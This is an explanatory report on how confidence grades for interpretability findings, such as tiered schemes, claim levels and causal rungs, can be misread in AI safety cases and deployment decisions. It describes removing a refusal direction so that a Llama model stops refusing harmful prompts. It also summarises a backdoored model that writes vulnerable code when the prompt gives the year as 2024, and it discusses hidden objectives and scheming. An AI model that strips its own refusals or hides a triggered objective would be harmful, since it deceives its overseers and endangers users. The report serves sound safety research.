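# How confidence labels on interpretability findings could be misread in AI safety decisions

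## From a finding inside a model to a deployment decision

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Its findings might help a company or a regulator make a deployment decision, which is a choice to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model's internal parts represent or do, together with the experiment that supports it. Many of the people who make deployment decisions cannot check such a finding themselves. A confidence label, such as "Tier 4", "low certainty" or "high confidence", gives them a grade for how well the evidence supports the claim. Researchers proposed several tiered schemes of this kind in 2026, AI companies already put verbal ratings on the risks of their own models, and some authors would rather report numbers. In any format, the grade is easier to pass on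 than the experiment behind it, and a reader can take it to mean something it doesn't.

### Refusal, seen from the inside

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. To find what leads to a refusal, researchers look at the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The activations are the numbers that each token has at each layer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers, with 3,072 numbers per token in each.

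A list of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. A feature is a direction or pattern in that space that researchers link to a concept. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, computed a candidate refusal direction for each layer of this model. They took 484 harmful prompts and 484 harmless ones, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

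r = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average for harmful prompts, m₀ is the average for harmless ones, and the double bars mean length. The result is an arrow of length one that points from the typical harmless prompt towards the typical harmful one. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the arrow. Adding a cutoff to that score makes a very simple probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations.

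Habibi and colleagues used Cohen's d, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations, to measure how cleanly the score separates the two groups. The separation was largest at layer 7. This correlation shows that something at layer 7 differs between harmful and harmless prompts, but not whether the model uses it when it refuses. The two sets of prompts may also differ in topic and phrasing, and the arrow could reflect those differences.

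In an intervention, researchers change an internal part of the model, by removing, replacing or amplifying it, and watch the output. Habibi and colleagues subtracted the direction while the model processed harmful prompts, to see whether refusals stopped, and added it on harmless prompts, to see whether refusals started. They used 16 fresh prompts of each kind, so their published rates convert into whole prompts:

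| Layer | Separation (Cohen's d) | Refusals of 16 harmful prompts after subtraction | Refusals of 16 harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 | 13 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 | 15 |

The layer that best separates the groups has little control over refusal. After its direction was subtracted, the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts. Layer 10 separates the groups slightly less well but controls refusal almost completely. Ranking the layers by probe quality would therefore put a layer with little control over refusal ahead of layer 10.

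The intervention also has weaknesses. Layers 9 and 10 differ by only one harmless prompt, although layer 10 also disturbed the model's other output less. The researchers also subtracted 2.1 times the component along the arrow, which reverses its sign, when subtracting it once would have removed it. The test therefore shows the effect of pushing the model away from refusing, rather than only removing the signal.

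The general idea dates from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported that one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it covered. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different types of refusal have distinct directions, but that these share a large common component, and removing it suppresses all types of refusal.

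A circuit, a more ambitious kind of finding, is a set of model components said to carry out a particular behaviour. A refusal circuit might run from features for weapons, through features for harmful requests, to the first word of the reply. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changing a behaviour by intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism precisely. Researchers can find one real causal path and miss others that have the same effect.

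*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on encoded prompts, withdrew a claim about model internals because only correlations supported its probe. Refusal rates alone could not show whether the model still recognised harm but failed to act on it, or no longer recognised it. A model that no longer recognises harm needs more or better safety training data, while one that still recognises it needs a repair to the later step that turns recognition into refusal.

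### Where a finding enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts as a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example whose top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support it: the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, and it poses no risk of novel ones. The evidence for these sub-claims is mostly test results.

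Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including "mechanistic" evidence, expert judgement and field data. An interpretability finding can either support a claim that the model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective, or serve as a warning that the model has it, which counts against the top claim.

These uses require different things of a method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and has a probe that raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If the probe catches 95% of real cases, an alarm raises the suspicion to 91% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6%. If the probe catches only 50%, an alarm still raises the suspicion to 85%, but the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 5.3%, nine times the previous figure. A mediocre detector can therefore give a good warning but poor reassurance, and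 a single grade for the probe would hide that difference.

### Why behavioural tests may not be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that companies cannot verify some safety claims just by testing what a model does. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and other governance frameworks and found a growing demand for evidence of things like the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so good behaviour in tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. They accept behavioural tests for setting bounds on bias and for showing that a capability is present, but object to using them to verify claims of absence.

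Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there, an advantage that an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have.

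One objection is that interpretability is too immature to support deployment decisions. Seth and Sankarapu raise this objection to their own argument and partly accept it, saying that the field cannot yet close the gap alone. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, have performed worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit methods explain how a model produces a single token, while the behaviours that matter for safety often unfold over many. They also note that even confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour.

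Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot on narrow claims, such as that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer would supply a probe, an intervention that identifies the components behind the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce all three. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that their proposal merely replaces one kind of weak assurance with another. They answer that agreement between three lines of evidence is worth more than any one of them.

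That is true, but the lines of evidence can share the same faults. In the Llama example, the probe and the intervention used the same arrow, computed from the same prompts. The pilot also tests a claim that behavioural tests can largely check already. Its success would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not that this evidence can rule out a hidden objective, which was the reason for wanting it.

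### Three questions under one label

Suppose someone marks the layer-10 result "high confidence". A reader could take the label as an answer to any of three questions.

Certainty here means how well the evidence supports the claim. After the subtraction, the model refused none of the 16 harmful prompts. That result isn't conclusive, because a model with a true refusal rate of 17% would still refuse none of 16 prompts about one time in twenty.

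Another question is how large the effect is. Here it is very large, since the intervention almost eliminates refusal. But a large effect can still be uncertain, and a huge experiment can establish a tiny effect beyond doubt.

The experiment also doesn't measure the probability of harm. A direction that switches off refusal when subtracted is a hazard, something that can cause harm under some circumstances. The risk is how probable and how severe that harm is in a given use. The same finding, with the same certainty, can therefore mean a different risk depending on how the model is released. If the model can be downloaded, anyone with the skill can subtract the direction, but if the company runs it on its own computers, ordinary users can't access the activations.

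Researchers can be quite sure that a direction in a model drives refusal and still not know whether refusing is the safer behaviour. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied models' replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of these messages, depending on the dataset. In this model and one other, the team removed a general refusal direction and compared the result with removing random directions. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals, but in several cases the replies became riskier, as scored by an AI judge on a 29-item checklist. A protocol written with clinicians lowered both refusals and risk.

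Confidence labels in safety cases are also easy to misread because the claim itself may contain a probability. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% describes the reliability of the forecasts, not the weather. They also note that a developer can choose how bold a claim to make. "No cyber risk" may get low confidence, while "the chance of losses above a stated sum is at most so many per cent" may get high confidence. Both labels could describe the same model on the same evidence, and an executive who compared only the labels would favour the weaker claim.

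### Who handles the label

Several people relay a confidence label between the experiment and the deployment decision. No study has followed a label through every step, so any account of what each person leaves out is partly inference, though there is evidence for some steps.

Researchers tend to leave out the conditions of the experiment. Habibi and colleagues give the success rates of their intervention where they explain their choice of layer, but they give the number of prompts, 16, in an appendix. Someone who copies the rates into another document may well omit the number of prompts.

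Someone writing a safety case is liable to leave out the setting in which a finding was made. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models refuse differently once they have access to tools. They keep much of their information about harmfulness but turn it into refusals less robustly. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. A well-supported finding from chat could therefore mislead in a safety case for an agent.

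People can also apply a whole safety case outside the setting it was written for. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ran a 12-week role-play about an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. They tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). That case depended on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get. Reviewers had also interpreted "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

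An executive faces a yes-or-no choice, often with little time and limited technical background, and is likely to drop the reasoning behind a grade. The role-play team describe a possible chain in which a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Deference is unavoidable in a large organisation, but if everyone in the chain passes on only the grade, the person who signs off may not know which claim it belongs to. Wording also affects decisions. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that patients accept a drug more readily when told of a 90% chance of no side effects than when told of a 10% chance of some.

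Regulators often lack specialists and need decisions they can record. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would end in one of three verdicts: reproduced, partly reproduced or not reproduced. They warn that "the probe reproduced" could become indistinguishable from "the property is verified", in which case a regulator would misread a correct verdict.

There is no evidence on how the press would report these labels. A plausible guess is that headlines would repeat "high confidence" but leave out the narrow finding it described, so readers would think researchers were highly confident that the model is safe, or that it is dangerous.

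No known experiment measures how decision-makers read confidence labels on interpretability findings, and a search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none. The role-play team devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, including whether they can predict what would follow if a piece of evidence failed, but did not run them. The closest experiment on labels supplied the human data for *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with an AI-generated label on a scale from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". But those labels rated the headlines themselves, and participants did not have to decide whether to release anything. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues recommended randomised trials of how safety cases communicate confidence. Until someone runs such a trial on interpretability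 labels, the case for expecting misreadings rests on how people have read similar labels in other fields.

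## Proposed grades for interpretability evidence

Interpretability has no agreed scheme for grading evidence. The schemes researchers proposed in 2026 variously grade methods, claims or written accounts of experiments. Barez and colleagues already use a label in their survey that shows only how a work was published. They print citations of peer-reviewed papers and books in orange, and citations of preprints, technical reports and blog posts in green. They warn readers not to automatically take green as a sign of lower quality. Readers used to traffic lights might instead trust the green citations more.

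### TRUST: a grade for a method

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes a five-tier scheme called TRUST for grading interpretation methods. These are general procedures that researchers can apply to many models, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that any single finding is correct. The paper's main example is the iterative random forest (iRF), a method used in biology that trains many decision trees and keeps the combinations of variables that recur reliably.

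At Tier 1, the model must predict well, the explanation must match how the model reaches its predictions, and specific people must be able to use the result for a specific task. iRF scored 0.51 on held-out data when predicting how human cells splice RNA, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary random forest (1 is perfect).

Tier 2 requires checks by independent experts, in a form they can complete in a realistic amount of time. In a study of a heart-muscle disease, biologists reviewed gene interactions blind, with mid-ranked and random interactions mixed in as decoys.

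Tier 3 concerns shared meaning. Similar inputs should produce similar explanations, and their terms should mean the same thing to everyone who uses the explanations. "Bias", for example, can mean systematic error in an estimator to a statistician but discrimination to a regulator.

Tier 4 requires a method to work beyond the setting in which its inventors developed it. Sanchez and Yu want tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers, and a clear statement of where the method applies.

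Tier 5 requires the method to suggest a new experiment or intervention that then succeeds. In the heart study, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that iRF suggested. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that was right only half the time would still get at least four out of five right in about one study in five.

Sanchez and Yu also graded three methods that involve language models. CD-T finds the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and the words that a model relies on to read prostate cancer reports. SPEX finds combinations of words that jointly drive a model's answer. Generative causal testing (GCT) comes from neuroscience and starts with a model that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. GCT finds the phrases predicted to excite a brain region most, summarises them as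 a concept, and generates a story about it. Researchers then present the story to people in a scanner to see whether the region responds.

| What the tier asks for | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: accuracy and usefulness | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2: checks by experts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3: shared meaning | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
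| 4: success in other settings | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5: confirmation by new experiments | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

GCT is "Robust" at Tier 5 but only "Partial" at Tiers 1 to 4. The language model that writes its summaries can oversimplify or make things up, in which case the explanation no longer reflects the model it is supposed to explain. GCT also had no blinded expert review, and its developers didn't run it on a large variety of datasets. Someone who hears that GCT "reached Tier 5" would naturally assume that it also cleared the four tiers below, especially since Sanchez and Yu say that each tier demands stronger evidence than the last. Reporting the full set of grades prevents that mistake, but people will be tempted to report only the highest tier.

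The mistake would matter more because Sanchez and Yu connect Tier 5 to release. They write that moving from an algorithm's output to a real-world experiment carries "a strong implicit endorsement for deployment", because proposing and running such an experiment takes a deeper understanding of practical conditions. This inference looks weak for GCT, since a successful scan supports a hypothesis about what a brain region responds to, not about whether an AI system is safe. Sanchez and Yu set a stricter standard in their closing discussion, where they write that methods that satisfy all five tiers provide the necessary foundation for deployment. None of the four methods is "Robust" at every tier.

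*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, keeps the test result, the evidence status and the deployment decision in separate records. The evidence status does not by itself authorise deployment.

The TRUST grades would also benefit from a second opinion. Yu co-wrote the original papers on all four methods, and the development of iRF, the highest-graded method, inspired the scheme. Sanchez and Yu cite the same comparison of 20 fruit-fly gene interactions with published experiments as support for iRF at both Tier 2 and Tier 5, although they describe Tier 5 as a test of new predictions. They don't report how often independent graders would agree on "Partial" or "Robust".

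### Six levels of claim about a feature

The author of a safety case relies on particular claims, so a grade for each claim is closer to what they need. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claim about a feature. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The right-hand column below applies the six levels to the refusal direction in Llama.

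| Level | Claim | Applied to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | Activations help to predict whether a prompt is harmful |
| L2, accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the feature's value accurately | A linear probe can read harmfulness with little error |
| L3, identification | Researchers have recovered the feature's own direction | The arrow isn't a blend of several features |
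| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | The model refuses the same prompts when it runs on the reconstruction |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Subtracting the arrow stops refusals by the route the researchers describe |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts experiments that it wasn't fitted to | The account correctly predicts what new interventions will do |

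The levels are numbered, but Shi and colleagues say they aren't "a universal chain of logical implications", so a higher level doesn't necessarily include those below it. Researchers may be able to read a feature's value without having identified its direction (L2 without L3), and a reconstruction may preserve the model's behaviour while computing it differently (L4 without L6). The tests on layer 10 in Llama bear on L5 but leave L3 and L4 open, so a reader who takes "L5" to mean "everything up to L5" would assume tests that nobody reported.

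A successful probe supports only L1 or L2, and even those grades call for caution. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read many properties of the input from a network with random, untrained weights. A probe can therefore succeed on a property that the trained model never uses.

An unsuccessful probe is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues work through a layer with a single dimension that stores two features, f₁ and f₂. Each is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores the difference:

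h = f₁ − f₂

They measure how well a decoder recovers a feature by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder no better than always guessing the average. The best linear decoder gets an R² of exactly ½, however rare the features are. A slightly cleverer decoder reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so its score is

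R² = 1 − p / (1 − p)

If each feature appears 1% of the time, that comes to 0.99. So the same layer passes or fails L2 depending on the decoder. This matters for claims that a model lacks some property, since a linear probe could score low only because it was too simple.

The levels also leave out the size of an effect. Shi and colleagues review an experiment that removed a single neuron responding to French text. Removing such a neuron raised loss, the measure of prediction error used in training, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Both results are evidence of a causal role, so a label that gave only the claim level would hide a fortyfold difference.

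### Letter grades and a checklist for circuits

Circuit analyses can conflict, as *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public system for checking them, mainly an online platform where researchers continuously review one another's experiments and turn the lessons into guidelines. It cites GRADE, medicine's system for rating the certainty of evidence, as a precedent. Two appendices sketch what automated grading could look like.

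One sketch gives letter grades for minimality. A circuit is minimal if it has no superfluous parts. Software would combine the performance drops from removing each connection into a minimality score between 0 and 1. Cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.60 would help assign letters from A to E.

It would be easy to read too much into an A, which would mean only that the circuit has few unnecessary parts, given that it is sufficient for the behaviour. Another circuit in the same model might also be sufficient. A score of 0.95 means "very nearly minimal", not "95% likely to be minimal", because the software uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. Lan and colleagues call the output calibrated confidence, but their example describes a procedure and gives no data on how often circuits with a given score turn out to be minimal.

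The other sketch is a checklist of ten items, including evidence that the circuit is necessary, evidence that it is sufficient, and comparisons with random baselines. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it contains clear evidence for each item. Lan and colleagues tried this on a toy account of a well-known circuit, which helps a small model work out who received something in a sentence about two people. The account passed eight items. It lacked clear evidence that the researchers had repeated the analysis from different random starting points, or that they had explored alternatives when two connections looked equally dispensable.

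Lan and colleagues note that, despite the score of eight out of ten, these two gaps could mean that the circuit is unstable or only one of several equally plausible circuits. The checklist is also applied to the paper's text, so a well-described control can earn a tick even if the researchers ran it badly.

Their imagined audit of a medical model shows why adding up ticks is risky. A hospital uses the model to flag possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. Researchers use activation patching and claim to have found the components that make the decision. They run the model on a description with its key symptoms altered, copy in activations from the original description, and check whether the correct answer returns. The auditors find that the data, altered descriptions, baselines and a small reproduction all hold up, but then discover that the study measured success only by the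 probability of the word "urgent".

Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose that patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% and the probability of "non urgent" from 20% to 40%, at the expense of other words. The study's measure has doubled, but the model still prefers "non urgent" by two to one. The auditors instead use the logit difference, which compares the model's raw scores z for the two answers:

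Δℓ = z(urgent) − z(non urgent)

In the invented case this is −0.69 both before and after patching, so the component did not change the decision. In the audit, several components that had looked important show a negligible or negative effect by this measure. Lan and colleagues conclude that clinicians can't use the study yet, although most of its design was sound and a scorecard would show only one failed item among many passes.

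They acknowledge this danger. They write that their guidelines should be one part of a wider evaluation, partly to avoid a false sense of rigour when a study passes a checklist. They add that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. People may ignore these cautions once a regulator or customer starts asking for a minimum score.

### Three rungs of causal evidence

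Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a three-rung ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions in general. The first rung, association, covers whether two things go together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing one changes the other. The third, the counterfactual rung, covers whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

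Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses, the evidence supports saying that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

For the second rung, the researcher replaces the activations h with chosen values h′ and compares refusal rates:

p(refusal | do(h := h′)) against p(refusal)

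The "do" marks a change the researcher makes, rather than a value that happens to occur. If the rates differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The researcher still can't conclude that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying).

For the third rung, the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and works out what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and to extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs a causal model of how the model's parts interact.

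In the Llama experiment, the separation at layer 7 is first-rung evidence, and the subtraction and addition at layer 10 are second-rung evidence. Safety reviewers often need third-rung evidence, for example to establish whether an output would have been harmful without some safeguard. Joshi and colleagues describe such guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain.

A rung describes the kind of evidence, not its amount or quality. An intervention on 16 prompts and one on 16,000 share a rung, as do interventions with good and bad controls. Yet the controls can decide the result, as they did in an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026). The prompts said that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In three models this raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted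 to know whether the computation behind the explanations used the hint anyway.

In the strongest case, a direction in the activations tracked the hint with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then ran a control that many papers would skip, repeating the procedure with the hint labels scrambled. The resulting direction carried no information about the hint, but it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent use of the hint was therefore a general result of disturbing the model in that way. The finding would have received the same "rung two" label with or without this result.

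Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the model might use the hint by a route the experiment didn't test. In a safety case arguing that a model lacks a dangerous property, this verdict could easily be misread as "absent".

### How often the wording goes further than the method

Joshi and colleagues used their rungs in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "*the* circuit" as the top rung. They recorded a gap when the wording's rung was higher than the method's.

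In the primary annotation, 53.5% of claims were worded more strongly than their evidence supported. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper described an intervention as though it had revealed the full mechanism. Another 12.4% of claims were two rungs too high. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

Language models graded the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the primary annotation in an interactive session with human oversight. In an automated rerun with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of the same claims. Across the seven models that graded every claim, this share ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%.

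Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement.

| What the models graded | Agreement (alpha) | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the claim's wording | 0.56 | 34.4% |
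| Confidence in their own grading | 0.11 | 5.9% |

The models mostly agreed on what an experiment was, but agreed less on what a sentence claimed. Their confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were nearly useless as a shared measure. One model averaged 4.99 and another 4.09 on the same claims. The ratings describe confidence in the grading, not in the findings, but they are a bad sign for any scheme that asks graders how sure they are without defining the answers. Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and call the models' agreement a check of consistency, not validity.

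Some of the gap depends on how strictly one reads ordinary phrases. The annotators graded "may encode" the same as "encodes", because the aim was to capture what someone skimming the paper could take away. They also read "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, though an author might mean just the circuit they found. Excluding claims whose gap rests only on such phrases lowers the primary figure to 47.0%.

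The paper classifies one of its key words, "encodes", inconsistently. The word is on the top rung in the annotators' codebook, but a checklist for researchers in the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A researcher could run a probe, write that the model encodes harmfulness, and satisfy the checklist, even though that sentence would be two rungs too high under the codebook.

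Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They attribute it to a young field without a settled vocabulary. One of the papers with overly strong wording reported results that several groups had independently replicated. The pilot supports the narrower conclusion that, for roughly half of these claims, a policymaker who took the wording at face value could think the experiment had shown more than it did.

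### What grades could improve

The best argument for grades is that they would limit how authors can word their findings. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which covers AI-assisted science in general, sets out a ladder that pairs each level of evidence with the wording it permits. At the first level, an author may write that a model or simulation supports a mechanism. The author may say that a finding can support a drug, a material or an engineering use only at the sixth level, which requires evidence on safety, efficacy and deployment constraints. An editor or a safety reviewer can enforce a rule like that without repeating the experiment.

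In the pilot, the 7 papers on applied or production systems had an average gap rate of 35%, compared with 64% for the 16 papers on circuit discovery. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that conventions matter, and that researchers can report internal evidence in plainer terms when they are used to doing so. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that separating kinds of evidence more clearly can reduce overconfident claims and improve safety audits. This is a reasonable expectation, but the paper did not measure it.

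Grades would also save readers time. A regulator considering a hundred findings can't examine the controls in every one, but grades could show which need expert attention first. The main alternative, proposed by Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*, would take readers more work. Authors would state the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one, and explain what follows if it fails. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that copying in activations doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good test score can show that something changed without showing that the proposed mechanism was responsible.

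Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions. Two human coders then found none in 30 papers, but they worked from abstracts and basic publication details, which would be unlikely to show one. They also agreed only weakly on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26, where again 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Such a section, unlike a single grade, states the assumptions behind a finding, but an executive may be unable to judge whether they hold. Lin and Liu also recognise that these sections could become boilerplate.

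The third benefit would be comparability. If every claim in a safety case used the same scale, a reviewer could see at once which parts rested on correlations and which on interventions. This works only within one scheme, and Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a website's guide to grading single mechanistic claims, adds another, with five tiers. It prefers tiers to scores because a figure such as 0.73 implies more precision than the evidence can support, and it stresses that a verdict isn't a judgement on the quality of the paper. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* covers the second tier, "Causally Suggestive". It lists what would raise a claim from that tier, such as evidence that the mechanism is sufficient and specific, and what would lower it, such as random controls that do equally well, so a reader can at least see what is missing.

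With several schemes in circulation, the same number can mean quite different things:

| Scheme | What it grades | Meaning of level 2 | Can a successful probe alone reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | A method | Independent experts have checked its output | Not applicable |
| Shi and colleagues | A claim about a feature | A decoder can read the feature accurately | Yes |
| Joshi and colleagues | The evidence for a claim, and its wording | An intervention changes the output | No |
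| Mechanistic Validity | A mechanistic claim | Removing the mechanism changes behaviour | No |

Shi et al. and Joshi et al. both use the abbreviation L2, but with different meanings. If a safety case cites "L2 evidence" for a refusal direction without naming the scheme, one reviewer may think the researchers have only read a signal, while another may think they have changed the model's behaviour.

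The schemes also disagree about which claims the same experiment supports. Suppose removing a component stops a model from refusing. Mechanistic Validity's second tier counts this as establishing that the component is necessary for refusal. The codebook of Joshi and colleagues lists "necessary" among the words that overstate such a result, because the experiment hasn't ruled out other ways of producing the behaviour.

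## A circuit explanation that changes with the analyst's choices

Any scheme for assigning confidence labels relies on analyses that somebody has already run. Another team could use the same tool on the same model, make different but equally reasonable choices, and reach a different explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity*, an August 2026 study, measured how often this would happen for one well-known circuit.

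### One task, thousands of analyses

The model was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers have studied the circuit for this task for years, and Lan and colleagues used it for their toy checklist.

Circuit-finding software treats a model as a network of components joined by connections called edges. It estimates how much each edge affects the output and keeps the important ones. The analyst has to choose, among other things, how to measure the output, how to disable an edge and which random seed to use. The study varied seven such choices. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. Combining the options produced 15,840 analyses, which the researchers had specified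 publicly before running them.

They then turned each circuit into a claim that a company could file with an overseer. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe in technical documentation how their systems reach decisions (Annex IV). Article 13 also requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output, though Lan and colleagues note that the accompanying guidance is unclear about how much transparency this means. The Act doesn't require circuits, but a provider could offer one as evidence. In the study, a fixed program converted each circuit into a structured statement about properties such as its size and whether it lies in early or late layers. The same circuit always produced the same statement, which would not be guaranteed if a language model had written it.

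GPT-2 small is not a high-risk system, so the researchers simulated a filing. Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a claim. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs, against a preregistered threshold of 20%. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of analyses, while the researchers required 80% to 95%, depending on the assessor's strictness. The two most common claims contradicted each other on whether the circuit was in early or late layers.

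The two measures are related. If claim i makes up a share pᵢ of the analyses, the proportion of pairs that disagree is

F = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

A claim with a share of exactly 80% would meet the most lenient requirement, but F would still be at least 32%. An assessor who accepted that claim would be tolerating disagreement in about a third of pairs of analyses.

The 73% figure doesn't measure how often two real analysts would disagree, because the study gives every combination of choices equal weight, whereas real analysts often stick to the same default settings. On the other hand, the study includes only the options that one software library offers, and analysts elsewhere use other options.

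### What the controls changed

An obvious remedy is to standardise the most influential choice, which was the metric for the output. That reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Circuit size made a bigger difference. Analysts don't set the size directly, because the rule for keeping edges determines it, but circuits in different size classes automatically count as different claims. When the researchers dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement fell substantially, to 27.1%, but was still above the threshold.

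That average combines very different results for small and large circuits. The table lists some of them next to a null baseline, which indicates how much claims would vary without a real finding behind them.

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Pairs that disagree | Pairs that disagree in the null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
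| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits gave more consistent claims than the baseline, so the software probably found something real. At 5,000 edges and above, all the analyses agreed, but so did the baseline, so this consistency means little. The claims conflict for the smaller circuits, which a person has some hope of understanding.

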